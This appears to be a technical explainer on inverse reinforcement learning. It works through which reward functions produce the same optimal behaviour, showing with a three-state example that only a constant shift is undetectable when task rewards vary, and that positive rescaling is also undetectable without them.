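# When two reward functions produce the same optimal behaviour in every environment, and what adding a constant changes

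## What makes two reward functions equivalent?

A reward function assigns a number to every state an agent can be in, and the agent acts to collect as much reward as possible over time. Two different reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour, often only because of the environment. For example, a tea drinker and a coffee drinker behave alike in a house that has only water. Two reward functions are behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same best behaviour in every environment, in which case it is hard to say in what sense they differ.

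The question matters most to people who infer rewards or preferences from observed behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function this way, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes degeneracy as a key issue, meaning that many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well. Economists who estimate preferences from people's choices over time call this the identification problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two literatures together. It helps to know which differences between reward functions can never show up in behaviour, because nobody can infer those differences from it.

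### A model with three states

The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. An environment is an MDP without its reward function.

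Suppose an environment has three states, A, B and C, with rewards θ = (0.5, 0.7, −0.3). The agent starts in A, where it can stay or move to B. Every action in B leads to C, and every action in C leads back to A. The only choice that matters is whether to stay in A and keep receiving 0.5, or move to B for 0.7 and then receive −0.3 in C before returning to A.

The agent collects a state's reward when it arrives there. An agent that stays in A counts as arriving again at each step, but it gets nothing for starting there. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adopt this convention and note that it differs from most IRL work without loss of generality. Counting the starting state as well would add the same amount to every policy's total and delay all other rewards by one step, and neither change affects which policy is best.

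A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. To compare policies one has to add up rewards that arrive at different times, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, does this by shrinking a reward by a factor of γ for each step of delay. In the example let γ = 0.5, so that the first arrival counts in full, the second counts half and the third a quarter. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying by 1 − γ therefore turns them into shares that add up to 1, and the value of a policy π from a state s becomes a weighted average of the rewards along the way:

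V^π(s) = (1 − γ) · E[ Y(s₁) + γ Y(s₂) + γ² Y(s₃) + … ]

Here Y is the reward function the agent maximises, s₁, s₂, … are the states it reaches, and E is the expectation over the random transitions.

An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state. Its existence needs proof, because the best policy from A might be a bad one from C. Rawat and Rust go through the standard argument. The best achievable values satisfy Bellman's equation, in which the value of a state equals the largest sum, over the available actions, of immediate reward and discounted future value. Applying the right-hand side of the equation to any two sets of values shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its original size, so only one set of values can satisfy the equation. Choosing the maximising action in each state then gives an optimal policy. If actions tie, there may be several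 optimal policies.

### Value as reward times occupancy

One can work out the value of leaving A by adding up the series 0.7, −0.3, 0.5, 0.7, … with its weights. A tidier way is to ask first how much time the agent spends where, and to bring in the rewards afterwards. The normalised state occupancy η of a policy lists, for each state, the discounted share of time that the policy spends there:

η(s) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ γ^(t−1) · 1(s_t = s) ], summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

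The term 1(s_t = s) equals 1 if the agent is in state s at step t and 0 otherwise. The agent is always in exactly one state, so the shares sum to 1.

In the example, an agent that always leaves A visits B, C, A, B, C, A and so on. Each visit counts half as much as the one before it, so the shares of B, C and A are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1.

| Policy | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Value under θ |
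| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Leave A | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 2.7/7 ≈ 0.386 |

The last column is the sum over states of reward times share. For leaving, that is (0.5 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 2)/7. This holds in general: the value of a policy, averaged over the starting distribution, is the dot product of the reward vector and the occupancy vector,

value of π = Y · η = Σ Y(s) η(s).

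When there are too many states to count visits by hand, we can compute η = (1 − γ) μP(I − γP)⁻¹, where μ is the starting distribution (as a row vector), P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, and I is the identity matrix.

According to *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025), occupancy is attractive because it lets one set aside the recursive structure of expected return. Each policy in an environment has an occupancy vector, and the agent picks a policy whose vector has the largest dot product with the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses the same criterion, but with shares for state-action pairs instead of states. The reward affects the agent's choice only through this dot product, so it is fairly easy to see what a change in the reward does.

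Staying is better here, even though B has a higher reward than A, but this result depends on γ as well as θ. The shares of B, C and A are in the ratio 1 : γ : γ², and leaving is better whenever γ is below 0.25. An agent that impatient prefers the immediate 0.7 and gives little weight to C.

### One person, many tasks

Amin and colleagues want to learn what a person cares about by watching that person in more than one task. They split the reward into the person's intrinsic reward θ, which stays the same across tasks, and a task reward R, which is specific to each task and known to the observer. A task is a pair (E, R) of an environment and a task reward, and in each task the person behaves optimally for θ + R.

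Their example is an autonomous car. The task reward R might reward the car for completing a parallel parking manoeuvre, which is simple to write down. θ stands for what makes driving good in general, such as courtesy towards pedestrians and other drivers, which is much harder to write down. A car that maximised R alone might park perfectly but box in the cars on either side.

In this setting, a learner proposes a policy for each new task. When the policy is noticeably worse than the person's own would be, the person demonstrates the right behaviour. The goal is to need as few demonstrations as possible, so copying old behaviour is not enough, and the learner needs to learn something that carries over to tasks it has not been shown.

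An observer can also use task rewards to measure intrinsic reward. Suppose a task in the three-state environment adds a bonus b to the reward of B. Leaving A then has the value (2.7 + 4b)/7, while staying still has the value 0.5. A person with intrinsic reward θ stays for any bonus below 0.2, leaves for any bonus above it, and has two optimal policies at exactly 0.2. By varying b and watching for the switch, the observer learns something about θ that watching the person stay in A would not reveal, however long the observer watched.

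### The definition

Amin and colleagues call two reward functions θ and θ′ behaviourally equivalent in all MDP tasks if θ + R and θ′ + R have the same set of optimal policies for every environment E and every task reward R.

Equivalent reward functions must have the same *set* of optimal policies; sharing some of them is not enough. For example, staying in A is optimal under θ. It is also optimal under the reward function that is zero everywhere, but only because every policy is optimal under that function. The two sets of optimal policies overlap but are not equal, so zero and θ are not equivalent.

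The sets must also agree for every task reward. Compare θ with (0.5, 0.6, −0.3), which values B slightly less. With no task reward, both lead the agent to stay in A, where staying is worth 0.5. With a bonus of 0.25 on B, leaving is worth 3.7/7 ≈ 0.529 to a person with θ, who leaves, but only 3.3/7 ≈ 0.471 to a person with the other reward function, who stays. The two functions are in different classes because they lead to different behaviour on at least one task.

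Equivalent reward functions must agree in every environment, which rules out some pairs that look equivalent in one. For example, (0.5, 0.6, −0.1) is 0.1 lower than θ in B and 0.2 higher in C. The loop through B and C spends twice as much discounted time in B as in C, so these differences cancel, and in this environment the two functions agree on the optimal policies for every task reward. But they can disagree in an environment where an agent that leaves A stays in B for good. If the task reward subtracts 0.15 in B, leaving is worth 0.55 under θ and 0.45 under the other function, while staying in A is worth 0.5 under both, so leaving is optimal only under θ.

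All tasks share the same set of states, set of actions (at least two) and discount factor. The starting distribution, transition probabilities and task reward can be anything, including transitions that no one could build. Few pairs of reward functions pass such a broad test, and more would pass if the family of tasks were narrower. Much of the apparent disagreement in the literature about how far behaviour determines reward comes from different choices of this family.

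### Two reasons why behaviour leaves the reward open

Any real observer sees only a few tasks, but a definition that covers all tasks is useful because it separates two problems that are easily confused. Amin and Singh (2016) made this distinction in an earlier version of the work, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a definition without task rewards.

Amin and Singh call unidentifiability *experimental* when the observations made so far fit several reward functions that other observations could distinguish. In their example, an agent in a grid of squares with walls takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts and stays there. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. In the first maze, both reward functions lead to the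 same moves. Amin and Singh then rearrange the walls. The agent's behaviour in one new maze shows that y is also rewarding, and its behaviour in another shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

*Representational* unidentifiability is the ambiguity about a reward function that remains after every possible experiment. Amin and Singh argue that if two reward functions lead to the same optimal policies in every environment, they are two ways of writing down the same incentives, and asking which one the agent "really" has is like asking whether a temperature is really in Celsius or in kelvin. Amin and colleagues conclude that an observer should try to identify only the equivalence class, since any member of it yields optimal behaviour in every new task. That seems right if the goal is to predict or reproduce optimal choices, but the class doesn't determine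 how well a person is doing in absolute terms.

The zero reward is not equivalent to θ, but no sequence of mazes can rule it out, because total indifference is consistent with any behaviour. Amin and Singh therefore count it as a representational problem. Known task rewards largely remove this difficulty. If a bonus of 0.1 is placed on B in the three-state environment, a person with no intrinsic preferences would collect it, because leaving is then worth 0.4/7 and staying is worth nothing. A person with θ would stay, because it would take a bonus of 0.2 to make them move. An observer who sees them stay can therefore rule out indifference.

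### The answer for rewards attached to states

Amin and colleagues prove that two reward functions are behaviourally equivalent in all MDP tasks if and only if they differ by a constant c added to every state's reward. The "if" direction holds because the shares in η sum to 1, so adding c raises the value of every policy by exactly c.

The added constant must be the same for every state. The functions (0.5, 0.7, −0.3) and (1.5, 1.7, 0.7) are equivalent because the second is the first plus 1 throughout. Adding different numbers to different states generally changes behaviour. For example, adding 0.3 to B alone makes leaving A worth 3.9/7 ≈ 0.557, so an agent that used to stay in A now leaves. The constant must also be added to any state the agent stays in after a task has ended, which is easy to forget when a program stops counting reward at that point.

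## Why is a common constant the only difference that never matters?

Adding a constant to the reward of every state doesn't change which policies are optimal, because the agent receives the constant whatever it does. In the same way, a fixed daily allowance gives a worker no reason to choose different work. Amin and Singh call the constant "background" reward. Amin and colleagues prove that it never matters, and they also prove the harder converse, that any other difference between two reward functions changes the set of optimal policies in at least one task.

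### Adding a constant keeps the ranking

Suppose θ′ = θ + c in every state, and take any environment and any task reward R. If a policy has occupancy η, its value to a person with intrinsic reward θ′ is

(θ′ + R) · η = (θ + R) · η + c · Σ η(s) = (θ + R) · η + c,

because the shares in η sum to 1. The policy gains c, and so does every other policy, however differently it divides its time between the states. The best policies stay best, ties stay ties, and a policy that fell short of the best falls short by the same amount as before.

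In the three-state environment, adding 1 to θ = (0.5, 0.7, −0.3) gives (1.5, 1.7, 0.7). This raises the value of staying in A from 0.5 to 1.5 and the value of leaving from about 0.386 to 9.7/7 ≈ 1.386, so staying is still better by about 0.114.

The dot product gives a policy's value averaged over the starting distribution, but an optimal policy has to be best from every state. The argument still holds because the shares sum to 1 for any starting distribution, including one that always starts the agent in the same state. The value from each state therefore rises by c.

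The published proof has a small slip. Amin and colleagues write that the *absolute* difference between a policy's two values is c for every policy. That alone would not be enough, since some policies could gain c while others lost it. The result still holds because the signed difference is also the same for every policy, as the calculation above shows.

### The same result from Bellman's equation

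We can also check the result one step at a time, without adding up a whole lifetime of rewards. If we leave out the normalising factor 1 − γ, the best achievable values satisfy

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ Y(s′) + γ V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Add c to every reward and guess that every value rises by some common number k. The left side then rises by k and the right side by c + γk, since the probabilities of the next states sum to 1. The two sides agree if k = c + γk, which means k = c/(1 − γ). Bellman's equation has only one solution, so the guess must be right. The bracketed sum rises by k for every action, so the same actions attain the maximum.

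With γ = 0.5, a constant of 1 adds 2 to every unnormalised value. The value of staying in A rises from 1 to 3, and the value of always leaving rises from about 0.771 to about 2.771. With γ = 0.99, the same constant would add 100. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula for the effect of a shift and notes that the added part does not depend on the state or the action, so it does not affect the choice of action.

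Amin and Singh prove the result with matrices. They start from a theorem by Ng and Russell: a policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ Y ≥ 0.

Here P_π holds the transition probabilities under π, and P_a holds those of an agent that takes action a in every state. Each row of the inequality compares following π now with taking a once and then going back to π.

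Now put a constant vector c·**1** in place of Y, where **1** is the vector of all ones. The rows of a transition matrix sum to 1, so multiplying **1** by P_π or P_a gives **1** again. It follows that (I − γP_π)**1** = (1 − γ)**1**, and therefore that (I − γP_π)⁻¹c**1** is just c/(1 − γ) in every entry. P_π and P_a both leave this vector unchanged, so their difference turns it into zero. (Amin and Singh get to zero by a slightly longer route, in which they show that the resulting vector equals γ times itself.)

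An observer who sees an optimal policy can write down the matrix inequalities as constraints on the unknown reward. The constant c drops out of every inequality, so demonstrations from any number of environments never constrain it.

### Fixed horizons and average reward

An agent might maximise something other than discounted reward. RL Theory, a set of online lecture notes, lists reward over a finite number of steps and average reward per step among the alternatives, and says that many results carry over, perhaps with a few extra conditions. The result in this section carries over to both of these alternatives.

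If every policy runs for exactly T steps, adding a constant c to each reward adds cT to every policy's total, or c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) if the agent discounts. The Technical University of Munich's *Machine Learning Worksheet 6* sets the undiscounted version as an exercise.

With a fixed horizon, the best action can depend on how many steps remain. Suppose the agent starts in A in the three-state environment, with three steps and no discounting. It does best to stay twice and then go to B, for a total of 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.7, because the episode ends before it has to pass through C. Staying throughout gives 1.5, and leaving at once gives 0.9. Adding 1 to every reward turns these totals into 4.7, 4.5 and 3.9. Later in an episode, the constant adds less to the remaining total because fewer rewards are left, but it adds the same amount whichever state the agent is in.

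For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, the constant adds exactly c per step, as Naik and colleagues note. In the example, staying in A averages 0.5 per step and always leaving averages (0.7 − 0.3 + 0.5)/3 = 0.3. Both averages rise by c. We can also write the average as a dot product, using ordinary shares of time instead of discounted ones, and those shares also sum to 1.

The argument fails for an agent that adds up undiscounted rewards forever. Two policies might have finite totals, say because both end up in a state with zero reward. Adding the constant to every reward makes both totals infinite, so the agent can no longer compare them to find the better policy.

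Whenever the result holds, every policy collects the same number of rewards, or rewards with the same total weight. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, therefore calls constant shifts innocuous only when the horizon is fixed or episode length is otherwise controlled. If a policy can end the episode early, the constant can change which policy is best.

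This also means that evidence other than optimal behaviour can reveal the constant. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider a judge who compares short pieces of behaviour, which may differ in length, and who makes more mistakes the closer their total rewards are. They prove that enough of these comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, including the constant. For example, the judge could compare a single arrival in C with nothing at all. Under θ the arrival is worth −0.3, which is worse than nothing, but after adding 1 it is worth 0.7, which is better than nothing.

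### Any other difference shows up in some task

For the other direction, suppose the difference between θ and θ′ varies across states. We need to find a task where they have different sets of optimal policies.

Amin and colleagues choose the task reward R = −θ′. A person with intrinsic reward θ′ has a total reward of zero in every state, so every policy is optimal for them. A person with intrinsic reward θ has total reward d = θ − θ′. Since d isn't constant, some states i and j have d(i) < d(j).

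We can now build an environment where the agent starts in i and can either stay there or move to j. State j is absorbing, which means the agent stays there whatever it does. The agent never reaches the other states, so we can make them absorbing too.

An agent that always stays in i gets the value d(i), while an agent that moves reaches j at the first step, remains there, and gets d(j). For the person with θ, staying gives d(j) − d(i) less than moving, so no policy that stays in i is optimal. For the person with θ′, every policy is optimal, including those that stay in i. The two sets of optimal policies differ, so θ and θ′ are not equivalent.

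The argument works even if nobody knows θ′. Behavioural equivalence requires the same optimal behaviour in every task, including the task with R = −θ′, whether or not anyone thinks of setting it.

Here are the numbers for θ′ = (0.5, 0.8, −0.3), which differs from θ only in B:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| θ | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| θ′ | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Task reward R = −θ′ | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
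| Total for the person with θ | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Total for the person with θ′ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B is the worse state for the person with θ, so let i be B and j be A. In the new environment, the agent starts in B and can either stay there or move permanently to A. The person with θ gets −0.1 by staying and 0 by moving, so they move. The person with θ′ gets 0 either way, so both choices are optimal. The original environment would not work here because it offers no choice in B.

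If θ′ is instead (1.5, 1.7, 0.7), the task reward −θ′ leaves the person with θ a total of −1 in every state. Staying and moving are then both worth −1 to that person, so every policy is optimal for them, as it is for the person with θ′. The first half of the proof shows that no other task distinguishes these two reward functions either.

Amin and colleagues also describe the result in terms of directions in which the reward can change. Suppose a vector v has the same dot product with the occupancy of every policy in an environment. Adding v to the reward then changes every policy's value equally, so we can't tell from behaviour in that environment how much of v the reward contains. The all-ones vector has this property in every environment. In the environment with states i and j, one policy spends all its time in i and another spends all its time in j, so v has the property only if v(i) =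 v(j). Only multiples of the all-ones vector satisfy this condition for every pair of states.

### What the proof needs

The agent needs at least two actions. With only one, there would be only one policy, which would be optimal under any reward function, so all reward functions would be equivalent. Any extra actions can duplicate one of the first two.

We also need some freedom to choose the environment. Amin and colleagues give an extreme example in which the agent's actions have no effect on where it goes. All policies then have the same occupancy, so we can't learn anything about the reward by watching the agent, whatever task reward we add.

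The proof uses only environments that have no randomness and contain a single decision. If the definition allowed only environments of that kind, the equivalence classes would be the same, so bizarre environments aren't the reason so few reward functions are equivalent. The proof does require that the agent can remain in any state for as long as it likes, which may be unrealistic. For instance, a driver can't stay forever in the middle of a lane change.

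The agent only ever visits i and j, so the task reward only has to cancel the difference between θ′(i) and θ′(j). It does this by adding θ′(j) − θ′(i) to the reward of i and nothing to the other states. In the numerical example, this is a penalty of 0.3 on B. The person with θ′ then gets 0.5 in both A and B and is indifferent, while the person with θ gets 0.5 in A but only 0.4 in B and so moves to A. Without task rewards, this step would be impossible, and multiplying θ by a positive number would also leave all optimal policies unchanged.

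Finally, the starting state matters if we judge policies by their average value over the starting distribution. The agent must sometimes start in i, because a bad choice in i doesn't lower that average if the agent never gets there. Amin and colleagues require an optimal policy to be best from every state, so the starting distribution makes no difference in their setting.

The proof also works for the other objectives, so a common constant is the only difference that never matters for them too. With a fixed horizon of T steps and no discounting, always staying in i yields T · d(i) and moving at once yields T · d(j). With average reward, the two policies yield d(i) and d(j) per step.

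### Does the result depend on ties?

The person with θ′ in the proof is indifferent between all policies, so they might happen to move from B to A, just as the person with θ does. An observer would then see no difference between them. The two count as different only because behavioural equivalence compares whole sets of optimal policies. This might look like a technicality, since watching a person do one thing doesn't show which other policies are optimal for them.

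Using the task reward R = −(θ + θ′)/2 instead, the midpoint of −θ and −θ′, removes the ties. The person with θ then has total reward d/2, and the person with θ′ has −d/2. In the environment with states i and j, the first person strictly prefers j and the second strictly prefers i.

In the example this means R = (−0.5, −0.75, 0.3). Being in B is worth −0.05 to the person with θ and 0.05 to the person with θ′, while being in A is worth 0 to both. The person with θ leaves B and the person with θ′ stays. Each has no other optimal choice, so the result would still be true if the definition required only that two reward functions share at least one optimal policy in each task.

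*From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) removes ties in the related problem of working out what optimal actions reveal about an environment's transition probabilities. It takes any optimal policy and adds a small bonus for each step on which the agent follows it. That policy becomes the only optimal one, however small the bonus is. We could not use this bonus here because it depends on the agent's action as well as its state, while our task rewards depend only on the state.

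Ties matter more when there is only one task. In the three-state environment with no task reward, only the full set of optimal policies separates θ from a reward of zero everywhere. Skalse and colleagues show that an observer can get the same information from a single policy if it takes every optimal action with positive probability. They call such a policy maximally supportive. An indifferent person who followed one would sometimes leave A, while a person with θ never would. But indifferent people often do the same thing every time out of habit, and then the observer learns less.

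### Reward on arrival and reward on departure

Amin and colleagues allow the discount factor γ to be zero, in which case the agent cares only about the next reward. The proof still holds because the agent receives reward on arriving in a state. An agent in i that stays gets d(i) next, and one that moves to j gets d(j). The difference between the two choices is d(j) − d(i) for every γ, including zero.

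Under the more common convention, the agent collects the reward of the state it is in before it moves on. With Y as the total reward and μ as the starting distribution, the value of a policy is then

value on departure = (1 − γ) · (Y · μ) + γ · (value on arrival).

As long as γ is above zero, this leaves the ranking of policies alone, but it shrinks the differences between them by a factor of γ. For the person with θ who starts in B, the advantage of moving to A is as follows:

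| Discount factor | Reward on arrival | Reward on departure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

At γ = 0, an agent that collects reward on departure counts only the reward of its starting state. Nothing it does affects that reward, so every policy is optimal in every task. All reward functions on states are then equivalent, and the second half of the result is false. The two conventions are therefore interchangeable for every discount factor except zero.

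### Agents that sometimes choose worse actions

So far we have assumed that people behave optimally, but many IRL methods assume that they usually choose good actions and sometimes choose worse ones. In one common model, which Skalse and colleagues call Boltzmann-rational, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β · A), where A is the action's advantage, meaning its value minus the value of the best action in that state. A larger β means the person favours better actions more strongly.

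Adding a constant c to every reward makes no difference here either. It raises the value of every action, including the best one, by c/(1 − γ), so the advantages stay the same.

Other differences still show up in behaviour, and the observer no longer has to worry about which of several optimal policies a person follows. For example, with R = −θ′, reward on arrival and β = 10, a person in B can stay or move to A again. For the person with θ, staying has an advantage of −0.1 and moving has an advantage of 0, so they stay with probability e⁻¹/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 27%. The person with θ′ has no preference and stays 50% of the time. Adding 1 to θ in every state would not change the 27% figure.

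Another model, entropy regularisation, gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably. The bonus depends on the policy and not on the reward function, so adding c to every reward still changes every policy's value by the same amount. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the constant as "impossible to get rid of from only observing expert policies". *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that the constant can be all that remains undetermined after an observer has seen these agents act in two suitably different environments. That paper lets rewards depend on actions as well as states, so the ambiguity is not limited to state-only rewards or perfectly optimal agents.

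## Is the scale of the reward free as well?

In 2017, Amin, Jiang and Singh proved that only the constant is free. Amin and Singh had treated the scale as free too in their 2016 paper, where θ and αθ + c are equivalent for every positive number α and every constant c (a change of this form is called a positive affine transformation). They compare rescaling the reward to counting money in cents instead of dollars.

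Both results are correct because they concern different questions. The 2016 paper has no task rewards and treats two reward functions as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies for any transition probabilities, any set of actions and any discount factor. The 2017 paper keeps the actions and the discount factor fixed but lets each task add a known reward R.

The answer depends only on the task rewards. Scaling does not change the optimal policies at any discount factor γ, and the proof that no further freedom exists works with two actions and any single value of γ.

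### Scaling without task rewards

If a policy has occupancy η, its value under αθ + c is

(αθ + c) · η = α(θ · η) + c.

A positive α multiplies all the differences in value between policies by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Under 2θ = (1, 1.4, −0.6), staying in A is worth 1 and always leaving is worth about 0.771, so the agent still stays. A negative α would reverse the order, and α = 0 would make every policy equally good, so α must be positive.

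Amin and Singh prove this (their Theorem 2) from Ng and Russell's matrix condition for optimality. The constant drops out of the condition, as before. The factor α multiplies every entry of the remaining expression, and because α is positive, it doesn't change which entries are negative. Exactly the same policies therefore satisfy the condition for θ and for αθ + c.

Later work often builds this freedom into its definitions. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), which is about measuring the distance between reward functions, treats two that differ only by a positive factor as equivalent, so the distance between them should be zero.

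Scaling and shifting preserve the ratios between differences in reward. In the three-state example, C is the worst state, B is the best, and A lies 0.8/1.0, or 80%, of the way from C to B under θ, 2θ and 2θ + 1. Amin and Singh give the example of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), which both have equal steps and so describe the same incentives.

### Why nothing else is free

For the converse, let u and v be two non-constant reward functions. Rescaling each so that its lowest reward is 0 and its highest is 1 doesn't change the optimal behaviour. If the rescaled functions are identical, u and v are positive affine transformations of each other. If they differ, Amin and Singh show (their Theorem 3) that u and v produce different optimal behaviour in some environment.

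Every environment in the proof has two actions, and each action has the same effect in every state. The agent's current action therefore doesn't affect what it can do later, so it should always take the action with the higher expected next reward. This is true for any discount factor γ. The proof has three cases.

*The worst states differ.* Some state s is among the worst under u but not under v. Let w be a worst state under v, and consider an environment where one action leads to s and the other to w. Always going to w is optimal under u, because w is at least as good as s. It is not optimal under v, because s is better than w.

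*The best states differ.* Some state s is among the best under u but not under v. Let b be a best state under v, and consider an environment where the agent chooses between s and b. Always going to s is optimal under u but not under v.

*The two functions have the same best and worst states, but after rescaling they give different rewards to some state s in between.* The rescaled functions both give the worst states reward 0 and the best states reward 1. Let u(s) < v(s), and let p be a number between the two. One action leads to s for certain. The other leads to a best state with probability p and otherwise to a worst state, so its expected reward is p under both functions. The agent with u prefers the gamble because p is more than u(s), and the agent with v prefers s because p is less than v(s).

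The following table gives an example of each case, comparing θ = (0.5, 0.7, −0.3) with another reward function.

| Difference | Other reward function | The two actions lead to | Choice under θ | Choice under the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst state | (−0.5, 0.7, −0.3) | A, or C | A | C |
| Best state | (0.8, 0.7, −0.3) | A, or B | B | A |
| State in between | (0.5, 0.6, −0.3) | A, or an 85% chance of B and a 15% chance of C | the gamble | A |

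In the last row, the gamble is worth 0.55 under θ and 0.465 under the other function, while A is worth 0.5 under both, so the gamble is the better choice only under θ. A bonus of 0.25 on B separated this pair earlier, but the gamble separates them without any bonus.

Under θ, the two options are equally good when the chance of B is exactly 80%, because 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.5, the reward of A. Under 2θ, they are equally good at the same probability, because 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, which is again the reward of A. Doubling the rewards doubles the value of both the gamble and the sure thing, so θ and 2θ cannot be distinguished by changing the probabilities.

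The proof for the setting with task rewards needed no randomness, because the task reward could take any value. Here something else must replace that freedom. With three states and two actions, there are only 3⁶ = 729 environments without randomness, and for a fixed γ each has finitely many possible sets of optimal policies. But there are infinitely many classes to tell apart, one for every position of A between C and B, so some reward functions from different classes would lead to the same optimal behaviour in all 729 environments.

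If γ can vary, as the 2016 definition allows, delay can weight states the way probabilities do. At γ = 0.2, an agent that moves to B for one step and then stays in C forever spends 80% of its discounted time in B and 20% in C. This is worth 0.5, the same as staying in A.

### The same result in utility theory

The gamble is much older than IRL. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about people who choose between lotteries, meaning options that give various outcomes with known probabilities. If a person can compare any two lotteries, does so consistently, and has preferences that satisfy two technical conditions, continuity and independence, then the person's choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

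The standard proof assigns the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The utility of any other outcome is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. For a person with reward function θ, the utility of A is 0.8. Amin and Singh use the same idea in a search procedure that tries different probabilities until it finds the point of indifference for each state.

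The shares in an occupancy vector η are non-negative and sum to 1, so we can treat them as the probabilities of a lottery over states. A policy's value is then the expected reward of that lottery, and an agent in an MDP is choosing among the lotteries available in its environment.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also prove that a utility function exists, starting from preferences. Amin and Singh assume from the start that the agent has a reward function and maximises its discounted sum, so only the uniqueness part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's result carries over.

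As is well known, choices between lotteries therefore give no basis for comparing the strength of two people's preferences. Without task rewards, a person with reward function 2θ acts the same as a person with θ in every environment, so nothing in their behaviour supports the claim that the first cares twice as much about everything.

### How a task reward sets the unit

Suppose the agent starts in A and can either stay there or move to B for good. With no task reward, it moves under both θ and 2θ. Now add a task reward of −0.3 on B:

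| | A | B with the penalty | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| θ | 0.5 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | stay in A |
| 2θ | 1.0 | 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1 | move to B |

The penalty is the same in both rows, but B's advantage over A is 0.2 in one and 0.4 in the other. In general, for αθ, the agent is indifferent between A and B when the penalty is 0.2α. An observer can therefore measure B's advantage in units of task reward by finding this penalty, much as one can measure how much somebody likes a flat by raising the rent until they move out.

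It's also possible to see this without an example. Since

αθ + R = α(θ + R/α),

a person with intrinsic reward αθ who faces the task reward R behaves like a person with θ who faces R/α. Doubling the intrinsic reward has the same effect as halving every incentive. In the table, the person with 2θ reacts to the penalty of 0.3 as the person with θ would react to one of 0.15, which isn't enough to make B worse than A. When R is zero in every state, dividing it by α changes nothing, and the scale is free again.

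A single task reward can be enough to determine the scale of θ if the observer can vary the environment. Suppose the penalty on B stays at 0.3 in every task. The totals are then (0.5, 0.4, −0.3) under θ and (0.55, 0.47, −0.33) under 1.1θ. A is the best state and C the worst in both, but B lies 87.5% of the way from C to A under θ and about 90.9% of the way under 1.1θ. An agent choosing between B and a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C would therefore take the gamble under θ and B under 1.1θ. The method fails only when the task reward is constant or θ is a multiple of the task reward plus a constant.

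With three states and no task rewards, behaviour therefore determines the order of the states and one number, the 80%. With task rewards, it determines two numbers, such as how much better A is than C (0.8) and how much better B is than C (1.0).

Amin and colleagues say in a footnote that a slightly more complex proof, from the 2016 paper, covers the case where all task rewards are zero. But that proof also fixes the highest reward at 1, while Amin and colleagues require only that one chosen state has reward zero and that all rewards lie between −1 and 1. If C is the chosen state, both (0.8, 1, 0) and (0.4, 0.5, 0) meet these requirements, and without task rewards no experiment can distinguish them.

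The 2017 result also assumes that the person takes the task reward at face value. Suppose the person instead maximises θ + wR, where w is a positive weight that the observer doesn't know. The behaviour then depends only on θ/w and R, so the scale of θ is free after all. A driver who cares half as much as expected about the reward for parking would behave just like one who cares twice as much as expected about pedestrians. Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Knowing θ/w is enough to predict what the driver will do in the next task, provided that w stays the same.

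### Mistakes can set the unit too

An agent that sometimes chooses worse actions reveals the scale even without task rewards, because it makes fewer mistakes when they lose more reward. For example, suppose the Boltzmann-rational agent from the previous section has β = 10 and must choose in C between moving permanently to A and moving permanently to B. Under θ, choosing A has an advantage of −0.2, and the agent chooses it about 12% of the time. Under 2θ, the advantage is −0.4, and the agent chooses A about 2% of the time.

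This is why results about such agents usually leave only a constant undetermined, while the 2016 paper also leaves a scale undetermined. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* shows that the reward can be recovered up to a constant from two suitably different environments or from two different discount factors. For rewards that depend only on the state, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a condition under which one environment is enough. The agent's actions must be able to influence the expected next value of every non-constant function of the state.

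But doubling θ has the same effect on a Boltzmann-rational agent as doubling β, so the 2% could come from a person with strong preferences or from a careful person with weaker ones. The observer has to know β in advance to tell which, just as the observer in the 2017 setting has to know how much weight the person gives to R.

### When every state has the same reward

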